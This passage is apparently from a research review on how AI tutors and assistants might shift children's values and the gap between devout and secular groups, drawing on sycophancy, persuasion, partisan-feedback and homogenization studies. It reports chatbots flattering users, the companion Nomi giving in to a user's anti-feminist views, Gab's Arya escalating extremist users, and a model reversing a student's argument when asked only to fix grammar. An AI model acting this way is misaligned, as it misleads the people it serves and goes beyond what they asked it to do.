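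If two opposed groups each moved 2.68 points away from the middle, the gap between them would grow by about 5 points. In the last section's example, separate curricula added 6 points to the gap in each generation. But Rathje's participants answered right after a short discussion, and more than half of such a shift might be gone within a month.

Reinforcement, like persuasion, seems to work through facts. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes three experiments. In the last, some chatbots gave facts and others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts made people more extreme, while validation mostly made the conversation more enjoyable. Someone who hears five true points in her favor and none against learns something from each, but she is mistaken if she treats them as a fair sample. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects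 of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested a version of this mistake on 557 people who were trying to discover a hidden rule. Feedback that fitted a person's current guess made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule, and an unmodified chatbot had much the same effect as a deliberately sycophantic one.

The best evidence against the fear that AI drives people apart comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). They gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, 30 in all, from how to invest to how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI, and everyone made a final choice. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer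 together than they would have been without the discussion. A more sycophantic version brought them together less, but it did not push them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 percent expected divergence.

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people allow for the AI's flattery and still learn something from the rest of what it says. The convergence was about as large for moral decisions as for others. It was larger among people who used AI at least once a week, who may have learned how much flattery to expect, which a ten-year-old may not have learned yet.

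The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. In neither did an ordinary chatbot make people more extreme. A strongly sycophantic one did, but on issues like abortion, where most adults made up their minds years ago and have heard the main arguments. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants faced an unfamiliar decision and leaned only slightly one way, so even a biased adviser could tell them something new. Many of a child's moral questions are probably more like that decision. The devout boy who asks whether to tell on a friend already leans one way, but he may never have heard the case for the other.

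Eder and colleagues had a thousand British adults spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as higher taxes for the rich, with an AI assistant that either shared their view or opposed it. Participants found the assistant that agreed with them more trustworthy, competent and persuasive, but their opinions moved more after talking with the one that disagreed. A child may therefore prefer a tutor that shares her views and change her mind less when talking with it.

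The evidence for the second result is weaker than for the first. People who give an unusually high rating once tend to give a lower one the next time, whatever happens in between. In this design, that drop would look like persuasion by an opposing assistant. Eder and colleagues had no control group without an AI, so they could not subtract it.

### How often AI systems disagree

These experiments mostly used chatbots instructed to agree or disagree. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten publicly available systems without adding any such instructions. Analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, posed as users who were drifting into antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants, or who already held such views, and classified 1,800 replies. One system, Arya, comes from Gab.ai, a fringe platform popular with the far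 right. It behaved so differently from the others that its results have a separate column.

| Type of reply | Nine mainstream systems | Arya (Gab.ai) | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user or set a boundary | 55% | 3% | 50% |
| Gave counterarguments without taking a side | 15% | 4% | 13% |
| Avoided the subject or refused to continue | 9% | 0% | 8% |
| Agreed without any challenge | 20% | 16% | 19% |
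| Encouraged or escalated | 2% | 76% | 9% |

Mainstream systems therefore challenged users nearly three times as often as they agreed with them. ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok agreed without challenge in 3 to 7 percent of replies, Gemini in 24 percent, and the companions Replika and Nomi in 42 and 49 percent. The average risk score for mainstream systems, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.6 at the start of conversations to 2.1 at the end. In one example from *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, Nomi conceded more and more to a user who blamed feminism for harming men, and said after ten exchanges that it would no longer defend feminism.

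The gap between companions and assistants may partly reflect how the test was designed. Dukić and colleagues tested only three companion characters, which they set up to be loyal, edgy and free of judgment. If a few words of description had that much effect, an ordinary family could probably change an AI's willingness to disagree quite easily. The analysts also wrote the users' side of every conversation, so the test measured the systems' replies and not anyone's beliefs.

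AI systems probably challenge users less on everyday questions of value than they did here. Companies have much stronger reasons to train their models to oppose antisemitism than to train them to defend Saturday babysitting or argue with a child who thinks obedience matters most. Cheng and colleagues used forum posts that were closer to everyday life, and the models sided with the writer about half the time.

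### Attachment

Attachment takes longer than one conversation to develop, so Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They randomly assigned each person to an affirming, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day.

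By the end, people with the affirming AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral AI. People with the affirming AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70. They felt more and more understood by the AI as the weeks passed, although it kept no memory of earlier conversations. Tutors and companions with memory might have a stronger effect.

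Two other results are more reassuring. People with the affirming AI did not spend less time with others, so at least over three weeks it did not replace human company, the possibility considered in the section on peers. They also did not become more certain of their views from one session to the next. If the effect of agreement built up steadily, it should have begun to show within three weeks. But three weeks is a short time, and participants were discussing their own habits and relationships, where there may be less to become certain about than in politics.

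Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether people who felt understood were also easier to influence. They probably are, because a child who takes her problems to an AI gives it more chances to shape her views, but there is mixed evidence on whether trust makes each conversation more influential. Eder's participants trusted the assistant that agreed with them and changed their opinions less. Dukić and colleagues point to a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after a long relationship with a Replika "girlfriend" that affirmed his delusions. One extreme case can't show how much the chatbot contributed, or how a companion affects an ordinary teenager's values.

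People seem to choose the kind of AI that could produce attachment. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55 percent picked the affirming one, mostly because they found it easy to talk to and felt it understood them best. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, however, found an extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Perhaps people want about as much agreement as current models give, or want more agreement when they discuss a quarrel with a partner than when they discuss an investment.

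### From adults to children

The participants in all of these experiments were adults. The average age was 46 in Eder's study and 43 in the hidden-rule experiment. Lasting change is more common among the young, so the same conversations might affect children more. But the effect could also be smaller, because arguments full of statistics may mean little to a ten-year-old, and parents and teachers can correct what children hear.

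How far an AI changes children's values could depend on how much they trust it, but surveys mostly show how much they rely on it. Stanford University reports that almost a third of American teenagers have used AI for "serious conversations" instead of talking to other people. About one in five use chatbots for news, according to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026). But a boy may ask a chatbot about a war because it is quick and never gets annoyed with him, and still believe his father when the two disagree. A better measure of trust would be whose answer children accept when an AI contradicts a parent or teacher, and whether that changes when they learn who wrote the AI's instructions. It would also help to know at what age children start to notice flattery, since many adults do not.

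A change in opinion is also much smaller than a change in values. Most participants rated a particular policy, a petition or their own conduct in one quarrel. Most changed answers in the General Social Survey proved temporary, and an effect reported minutes after a chat is even more likely to fade. The experiments show that conversation with an AI can change opinions and prompt small actions, and that a strongly sycophantic AI can make people surer of themselves, but none measured whether people came to care about different things.

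### What a decisive study would measure

A much better test would recruit children aged about ten from groups whose values differ, such as devout and secular families. Researchers could randomly vary settings that families already choose between, since it would be wrong to assign a devout child a tutor designed to undermine her faith. One group might use a tutor that remembers and adapts to each child, another the same tutor with its memory switched off, and a third a tutor that follows their parents' written instructions.

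Every year, the researchers would ask the children and their parents the same questions about their values, away from the AI. They would also give them tasks that require a real sacrifice, such as sharing money or helping someone from the other group. The researchers would need records of the conversations to see which positions the AI took, and lists of the children's friends to see whether the AI changed whom they spend time with. The main result would be the gap between the two groups under each setting. An average over all the children could hide this gap, because opposite shifts among devout and secular children would cancel out.

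Such a study would have to be large. Suppose an adaptive tutor moved each group by a tenth of a standard deviation, in opposite directions. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this by comparing just two settings, researchers would need about 3,100 children who stayed to the end. If a third dropped out, they would have to start with about 4,700. They would need even more if they assigned whole schools instead of individual families.

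Following the children for a year after they stopped using the tutor would show whether its effects last. Following them to age 25 would show whether any difference remained after they left home. To observe entrenchment, researchers would have to wait until they could study the children's own children, which took the Youth-Parent Socialization Study 32 years. The tutors in the experiment would be obsolete by then, so the yearly results would be more useful to parents and schools than the final one.

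## Whether different groups will raise children with different AIs

An AI can keep the town's devout and secular families apart only if it answers their children differently, for example when they ask whether it is wrong to lie to protect a friend. Families could get different answers by choosing different products, or by using the same product if it adapts to each of them. The second case would be harder to notice, since both groups would name the same app in a survey.

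### Assistants built for one group

Some AI products already serve a particular faith. Magisterium AI uses Catholic Church documents to answer questions, and The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Bible Chat, a Christian app, had more than 30 million downloads. Downloads overstate regular use, however, and neither product is a homework tutor.

Political assistants exist too, though not all are good. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in which five mainstream chatbots and two overtly political ones took quizzes that place people on a partisan scale. Newer models from conservative social media sites performed unevenly. Grok was the only chatbot whose answers had changed much in response to the political shift in Washington. Its maker, xAI, had promoted it as an alternative to "woke" assistants. Even so, The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots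 still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok 4.3 also leaned left, although it gave more right-leaning answers than its rivals. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, compared with 43 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The leading products therefore differ, but less than their reputations suggest.

Governments also influence what assistants tell people. China requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", as Timoneda notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026). The language of a prompt can also affect the answer. PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* describes research in which Chinese prompts produced answers more focused on relationships and English prompts produced more individualistic ones. An immigrant mother and her daughter might get different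 advice from the same app if they write to it in different languages, which would widen the generation gap in their home.

Some countries have chosen one assistant for their schools. In 2025 Estonia arranged to offer ChatGPT in its upper secondary schools, and that December El Salvador's government and xAI announced a plan to bring Grok to more than a million pupils. Such programs give a country's devout and secular pupils the same assistant, so they are more likely to widen differences between countries than within them.

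### How far parents and schools can set a general model

A group does not need its own model if it can give its values to a general one. OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision on October 29, 2026. The Spec's chain of command puts OpenAI's own limits first, then the instructions of developers, meaning any company, school or church that builds a product on the model, and then those of users. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains that most rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

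One of those defaults is that the model should approach questions objectively. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. The devout parents' written request for answers from the standpoint of their faith therefore seems to be allowed. The Spec is meant to prevent what the secular girl's tutor has done, slowly adapting its moral answers to months of her remarks. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

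OpenAI's chain of command gives schools more control than it gives parents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds it essentially unchanged by the revision and notes that users can still explicitly override any principle set at the user level. A school that builds its own tutor has a developer's authority over its pupils. A parent who types instructions into a child's ordinary account has only a user's authority, and so does the child, who could presumably tell the model to ignore those instructions. ChatGPT's parental controls, as introduced in 2025, let parents turn off memory and set quiet hours, but not choose a moral or religious outlook. Parents who want instructions that their child cannot cancel may therefore need a separate product, even if it runs on the same model.

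The Spec is less clear about a tutor that presents a religious claim as settled fact. Under the Spec, the model should be truthful about what it knows and strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. But a parent's choice about how to raise a child can conflict with the child's ability to choose. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) added principles for users aged 13 to 17, but they concern safe and age-appropriate behavior.

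Anthropic's rules for its Claude models put more weight on character and judgment, but lead to a similar position. Under its constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions by default, and businesses that build on Claude can change many of its defaults. They may restrict what it discusses, but they may not turn it against its users. Claude should also tell users when it can't help with something, so that they can look elsewhere. A tutor for a strict religious school could decline to discuss evolution, but it should tell students that it is declining, so that a curious child would at least know there was something to look up.

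### When each model learns from its own users

Models could also diverge without anyone planning it, because companies train new versions partly on users' feedback. If Democrats mostly used one model and Republicans another, each model would be trained on feedback from a different group. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a possible feedback loop in which people choose a model partly for its politics, their feedback moves it toward their views, and the change attracts more people like them.

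Törnberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by several of them as evidence that politics affects which model people choose. In it, 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later chose one for a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap between the parties grew from 10.3 percentage points in an initial task to 19.9 in the paid one. Of all participants, 71 percent returned to a model they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Habit or a settled opinion about which model is best may explain some of this.

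Brand names probably strengthen such loyalties. Figures in the paper imply that about 77 percent of participants who saw the systems' real names returned to an earlier choice, compared with about 65 percent of those who saw neutral labels. *@Grok Is This True?* reports an experiment on fact-checks with 1,592 Americans. When participants knew which model had written a fact-check, their reactions split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity, a rival.

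Törnberg and colleagues then tested whether feedback from different audiences changes a model. They made two copies of each of three open models (Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B). Each model wrote eight answers to each of 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagreed, and simulated users compared the answers. For one copy, 90 percent of these users were Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and for the other the proportions were reversed. Each user preferred the answer most popular in their party and rejected the least popular. Training then made each copy more likely to give the answers its audience preferred.

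On 160 new questions with large partisan gaps, Qwen's two copies chose different answers 41 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for GPT-OSS's and 12 percent for Mistral's. The researchers repeated the process five times for each model, and every time the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies still differed on 34 to 40 percent of questions about subjects the researchers had left out of training, such as foreign policy. The political differences between the other two models' copies carried over to new subjects less consistently.

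The researchers designed this as a stress test. Their simplified calculation for two competing models implies that a 19.9-point gap in choice gives each model an audience split about 60 to 40, and that a 90 to 10 split would require an 80-point gap. Under lighter training, the copies of Qwen and Mistral differed on only 3 to 4 percent of questions. Unlike real users, the simulated users never disagreed with others in their party, and the models are much smaller than those most people use. Törnberg and colleagues also didn't train any pairs of copies on the same feedback, so chance may explain some of the differences, though not their consistent political direction.

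### How the loop could run away

No experiment could follow years of choice and training, so Törnberg and colleagues simulated them. They placed 5,000 users on a scale from –1 (left) to 1 (right), in two equal camps centered at –0.4 and 0.4, and added four models with small random differences near the middle. In each round, every user picks a model and is more likely to pick one with similar politics. Each model then moves a little toward the average feedback of the people who picked it, while a weaker force, which stands for the company's efforts to keep its models neutral, pulls it back to the center. With the main settings,

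new position = old position + 0.05 × (users' average – old position) – 0.01 × old position

A model at 0.10 whose users average 0.30 moves to 0.109. If its users stayed the same, it would eventually settle at 0.25. But as it moves right, it loses some left-leaning users and gains right-leaning ones, which raises the average it is moving toward.

Whether small differences between models grow depends on how sensitive users are to a model's politics. A rough calculation from the researchers' equations puts the tipping point at a sensitivity of about 2.9. The average user is 0.41 from the center, so when differences are small, the political gap between the models' audiences is 0.41 × sensitivity times the gap between the models themselves. The models move apart if this multiplier is greater than 1 + 0.01/0.05, or 1.2. The choice experiment is consistent with sensitivities from about 1 to 4, depending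 on how large a political difference participants saw between the systems. With the slower learning that Törnberg and colleagues measured under lighter training, the tipping point rises to almost 4.

The spiral is therefore possible but requires parameter values near the top of the plausible range. In the main simulation, which uses a sensitivity of 4, the models diverge widely. Each model's starting position almost entirely determines whether it ends up on the left or right, so a slight early reputation for leaning one way could last. A tendency to return to the same model can also produce the spiral in borderline cases. But shuffling the feedback among models, so that none learned from its own audience, largely eliminated the differences.

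Nobody has tested whether people notice the differences that such training produces and choose models accordingly. The simulated users also have fixed views and choose their own models, while a ten-year-old's views are still forming and an adult or a school often chooses the tutor.

### Quality, price and school purchasing

Most parents want a tutor that teaches fractions well, which favors the large companies. A small group is unlikely to train a model that matches the best general ones, and devout parents may not accept worse exam results for better religious teaching. The choice experiment gives this argument only limited support, because people still chose AIs along party lines when they were paid for accuracy. But they were choosing among well-known general systems, so they may have given up little quality. A family that replaced ChatGPT with a weak religious model would give up more.

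Quality and price discourage groups from building separate models much more than from giving their AIs different values. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, while writing a page of instructions for one costs almost nothing. A church could offer the best available mathematics teaching and its own moral guidance in the same product, if the model's developer allowed it.

A few companies already dominate the market. OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, according to Timoneda, though they count activity differently. In the Pew Research Center's autumn 2025 survey, 59 percent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT and 23 percent had used Google's Gemini. Timoneda argues that a partisan answer does more harm to a large company because it attracts more scrutiny, which should discourage large companies from openly taking sides. They might still sell several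 versions with different political views. Hall, a researcher whom Stanford GSB interviewed in 2025, thought that offering such a choice could lower the stakes, since no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also worried that people would hear only what they already believed.

School purchasing could reduce or increase differences between groups. If a district buys one tutor for all its pupils, devout and secular children will use the same system for schoolwork, which surveys find is the most common use. A network of religious schools can just as easily buy or build its own. Purchasing would then reduce differences within mixed schools but increase them between separate ones, where differences in teaching have the largest effect on the gap.

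If families use separate products, those products will therefore most likely be a few shared models with different instructions added. It is unknown how many families would want this, though religious demand is likely to be stronger than political demand.

### One product, different answers

Most children will probably use a general assistant, so it matters whether that assistant treats them alike. Timoneda tested this with 7,500 conversations across six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a view on a topic over seven messages of small talk, then asked the system for its own position and twice pressed for a direct answer. The scripts for each topic differed only in the user's views.

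The systems behaved very differently on abortion. GPT-5.5 took a position in most cases and adjusted it toward the user's. Google's open model Gemma would not take a position with any user. Claude Opus 4.8 took one with strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never with others. Grok 4.3 moved toward conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers. Some systems had already adapted to the user during small talk, before the user asked anything. By the end of the small talk, replies from the Chinese model DeepSeek averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones, on a scale where 0 means abortion should always be illegal and 10 means it should always be legal.

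On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave firm answers regardless of who asked. So the systems adapted least where the facts or the moral verdict are settled, and more on a contested question of value, the kind on which devout and secular families differ. All six also agreed with the user about whether pineapple belongs on pizza, a question Timoneda included to show that they could adapt when nothing was at stake. A child's everyday moral questions, such as who should look after a little brother on Saturdays, may be closer to the pizza question than to abortion.

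These conversations gave the systems unusually clear signals, because the user stated a view on the subject of the test question. But every system could also place users correctly on a general political scale, and Grok's answers on gun control varied with what people had said about abortion. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) likewise found that models adapt political answers to the person they infer is asking. Timoneda tested the three commercial systems through developer interfaces, so consumer apps with memory and extra instructions might adapt more or less. The tests of GPT-5.5 also predate OpenAI's October revision.

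Companies have a commercial reason to allow this because people tend to like an AI that agrees with them. Feedback can also teach a model to adapt this way, as Törnberg and colleagues found in a smaller experiment. They trained a single copy of each model on an equal mix of Democratic and Republican preferences, with each example labeled by the user's party. They then asked each model new questions, telling it that the user was a Democrat or a Republican. The table shows how often the answers differed, alongside the results for separate copies.

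| Model | Two copies with opposite audiences | The same, with lighter training | One copy, told the user's party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 3% | 3–4% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 4% | 19–24% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 21% | not tested | less consistent |

Törnberg and colleagues found that one copy of Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers more often than two copies trained on opposite audiences differed from each other. Qwen showed the reverse, but they trained each model only once in this experiment, so the contrast may be partly chance. They suggest that adapting to each user might reduce the pressure for models to split, since one system could then please both parties. Democrats and Republicans would still get different answers, but from the same product.

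A small difference in a product that everyone uses can matter more than a large one in a niche product. Suppose an AI tutor has a weight of 10 percent in a child's values, and a general assistant that treats everyone alike is at 50 on the town's obedience scale. If a quarter of devout families switch to a religious tutor at 70, the average tutor for devout children moves to 55, which adds half a point to the gap between the two groups' children. If every family keeps the general assistant but it moves halfway toward each family's outlook, putting it at 60 for devout children and 40 for secular ones, the gap grows by 2 points. The weight and the positions are invented, but the comparison depends mainly on how many families use each product.

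### Pooling feedback

A company can stop its models from following separate audiences by training them all on feedback from everyone. Törnberg and colleagues tried this with an even smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replacing increasing shares of each copy's partisan audience with a sample of the whole population. The two copies differed on 31.9 percent of new questions when they shared no feedback, 16.9 percent when they shared half, and 3.8 percent when they shared all of it. The researchers ran each condition once, and another run with the same settings and no shared feedback gave 26.9 percent, so differences of about five points could easily be noise, but the fall to 3.8 percent is much larger.

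Pooling disadvantages minorities. If devout families are a tenth of a model's users and everyone rates answers by their own outlook, the pooled average on the obedience scale is 34. That is 4 points from the secular parents and 36 from the devout ones, which would give devout families more reason to look for a separate product. Gârbacea (2026) makes a similar argument against pooling in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, saying that a model trained for the average user may suit nobody and serves people with minority preferences worst. Gârbacea prefers models that adapt to individuals within common safety limits, and accepts that this risks creating filter bubbles and locking in values.

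Many of Gârbacea's examples concern how a model explains things, such as how formally or technically. A tutor could adapt in those ways without changing its moral answers. It could give the devout boy more worked examples and the secular girl shorter ones, but give both the same answer about lying to protect a friend. But Gârbacea also wants models to respect differences in moral outlook, and that goal does conflict with pooling.

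Pooling also affects only what a model learns from its audience as a whole. The identity-cue experiment used an equal mix of both parties' preferences, but Mistral still learned to answer each party's users differently because the training data included each user's party. Pooling doesn't affect a parent's written instructions or a model's memory of past chats either. If rival companies attract different groups, each could pool all of its own feedback and their models would still diverge. Törnberg and colleagues suggest shared reference data and independent audits across companies, but they expect voluntary cooperation to be difficult because companies want to protect their data and please their existing customers.

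## When children of different groups share the same AI

If the maker of a general assistant limits how much it adapts to each user, the devout boy and the secular girl will get much the same answer when they ask whether a grown daughter may move away from her aging parents. Sharing such an assistant could make the two groups' values more alike while moving children's values further from their parents'.

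### What a common teacher does to the gap

The gap ratio from the section on peers can be extended to include such an AI. Let m be the share of a child's influences outside the family that comes from one AI, which gives every child the same answers. The rest comes from people, in the same mix as before. Only that remaining share, 1 − m, can carry over a difference between the groups:

λ = τ + (1 − τ)(1 − m)(2h − 1)

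With τ at 0.3 and h at 0.7, λ is 0.58 without AI. If a shared AI provides half of all outside influence, λ falls to 0.44. If each child's parents set the AI instead, its weight is added to theirs, which raises the parents' weight from 0.3 to 0.65 and λ to 0.79. The AI can therefore make a difference between groups fade faster or last longer, depending on who sets it. This is an illustration with invented weights, not a published result.

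The table applies it to the obedience scale, with devout parents at 70 and secular parents at 30.

| Source of half the outside influence | λ | Devout children | Secular children | Gap after one generation | Gap after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, as before | 0.58 | 62 | 38 | 23 | 8 |
| Shared AI at 50 | 0.44 | 59 | 41 | 18 | 3 |
| Shared AI at 20 | 0.44 | 48 | 31 | 18 | 3 |
| AI set by each child's parents | 0.79 | 66 | 34 | 32 | 20 |

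The shared AI's position doesn't affect the gap between the groups, but it determines how far each group's children move from their parents. With the AI at 20, devout children move 22 points and secular children only 1. If the AI stayed at 20, the town's average would fall from 50 to 28 in three generations.

A shared AI has the largest effect where children rarely meet the other group. At an own-group share of 0.9, it lowers the gap ratio λ from 0.86 to 0.58, so the gap halves in 1.3 generations instead of 4.6. Where children already mix fully, it leaves λ unchanged.

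Using the same product is not enough to bring the groups together, however, if the product adapts to each child. At h = 0.7, the people around a devout child average 58 on the scale, and those around a secular child average 42. An assistant that answers the devout child from a position above 58 and the secular child from one below 42 keeps the groups further apart than the people it replaces would. The assistant in the last section's example, which moves halfway toward each family, to 60 and 40, would therefore be slightly worse for convergence than no AI.

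The assumed half of all outside influence is probably far more than AI has now, since children use it mainly for schoolwork. The formula also assumes that the AI replaces both groups' company in proportion, that children accept its answers as readily as anyone else's, and that parents do not react. Parents could cancel the whole effect by raising their own weight from 0.3 to about 0.48. Bisin and Verdier's model predicts such a reaction, and some German Americans seem to have reacted this way to the ban on German in schools.

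Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyze a similar model of writing style, in which each writer has a preferred style but also adapts to an AI's. If all writers give a shared AI's style half the weight, the differences between them shrink to half their original size and stay there, because the writers' own preferences never change. Differences in values passed between generations would instead keep shrinking, because children start from their parents' values, which have already moved. In the writing model, retraining the AI on its users' writing moves the common style but leaves the differences between writers the same size, while personalized AIs can preserve distinct styles. They also find that writers may conform more than is good for everyone, since each gains clarity and ignores what others lose when a distinctive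 voice disappears.

### Whose values a common AI expresses

Families that use different assistants may still have something close to a common teacher. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and used a standard measure of similarity to compare the answers. Answers from different companies' models were strikingly alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When the researchers asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

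Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two answers to the same request will look similar on this measure. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent still passed the original paper's threshold of 0.8. Ordinary pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Rivers also appeared in about 80 percent of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models, though changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. But similar metaphors are weak evidence that assistants share moral views, and the last section described large differences between assistants on abortion.

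The evidence on personal advice is more direct. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three leading assistants on ten dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, framed for users in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (the group comes first) to 5 (the individual comes first), the 840 answers averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local survey responses. The difference was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist than the survey responses, perhaps because the models had learned an outdated stereotype. The assistants leaned furthest toward individual choice on marriage and women's careers, but were more deferential than survey respondents on whether to challenge a manager.

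The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size. Two other AI models scored the advice, and their scores agreed only moderately. Jeripity Venkata also had to compare advice on a particular dilemma with answers to a general survey question, for example on divorce. But *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier test with results in the same direction, in which five GPT models gave survey answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

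Telling an assistant where the user lives does little to correct this. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey. Before the user's country was named, the models' answers differed from those of people there by about 0.3 to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Naming the country changed the answers by about 0.16, but brought them at most 0.04 closer to that country's, and moved one model's slightly further away. Three of the four models came closest when asked to predict how someone from the country would answer, so they apparently contain more information about local values than their own answers reflect.

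The same model can answer differently in different languages, as with the immigrant mother and daughter in the last section. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the direction of the shift depends on the topic. Two groups that speak different languages at home might therefore converge less than the formula predicts.

If general assistants favor individual choice in family matters, they probably fall below the middle of the town's obedience scale, which would make the row with the AI at 20 more realistic than the row with it at 50. The children of devout parents would then move much further than the children of secular parents. This step is uncertain because the studies compare countries, and religious and secular families in one town may not differ in the same way.

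### What happens to people's writing

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, 55 of whom could use an AI model as they liked. The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9 percent higher, in relative terms, among heavy users, who had the AI generate much of the text, than among people without AI. Heavy users also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Light users, who mostly looked things up or asked for advice, wrote essays much like those of people without AI.

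Heavy use may not have caused all of this. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants decided how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion about money may have been happier to let the AI write.

A second test avoids this problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had three models revise them. The students' own revisions had changed the essays in many directions. The models' revisions changed them more, and all in a similar direction, toward supporting self-driving cars. One student had argued that America was not ready because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model asked to correct only the grammar changed this to say that the benefits did outweigh the drawbacks.

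Neither test shows that a writer's opinion changed. But if the devout boy's AI softens his essay on obedience before he reads it to the class, the secular girl hears a milder view than he holds. The two might then seem to agree more than they do and influence each other less.

Other studies find less variety across whole collections of work produced by AI or with its help. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times more variety to a collection than essays by GPT-4. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case from an experiment on inventing toys, in which only 6 percent of the ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, whereas all of the ideas produced without it were. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that most such research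 compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people. These comparisons provide little evidence about the more common case, in which a pupil writes an essay with some help from AI.

### Shared wording and shared values

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) warns that language models could make people's language, perspectives and reasoning less varied. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, replies that people can come to express themselves in similar ways without thinking alike. He tested this on 61,565 public programs people wrote for 285 contests on the website Kaggle. In these programs, how the code is written can be separated from the method it uses.

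Programmers often pick an arbitrary number to start a random process. By May 2026, 92 percent of the Kaggle programs that set such a number used 42, a joke from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. After ChatGPT's release, the programs also became more alike in details such as variable names. But Burtch found no significant narrowing over time in the methods people used, although contests with more signs of AI use had slightly less varied methods on one of his two measures.

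He explains this by saying that people tell the AI what they care about and let it decide the rest, so only the parts it decides become alike. Contests also reward people for finding a different method, which schools and families may not do. If he is right, the effect on a child's values depends on what she asks for. When the secular girl wants help with a speech on why children should question authority, she has already chosen the value, and the AI supplies the wording. If she asks what she owes her little brother, she lets the AI choose the value too. Asking for advice is therefore more likely to lead to shared values than asking for help with writing. A ten-year-old also probably has fewer settled views to put into her request than an adult does.

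Even changes in wording are hard to measure. Many studies convert each text into a list of numbers and calculate how similar the lists are. Liu had used this method on two Reddit forums, where conservatives' comments appeared to grow more alike after late 2022 while liberals' changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that this version of the measure mostly tracked the length of the comments. When they swapped every comment for a random one of similar length, they still got 81 percent of the difference between the two camps' trends. After correcting for this, they found that the camps had converged between 2019 and 2022 and had stopped converging before ChatGPT appeared.

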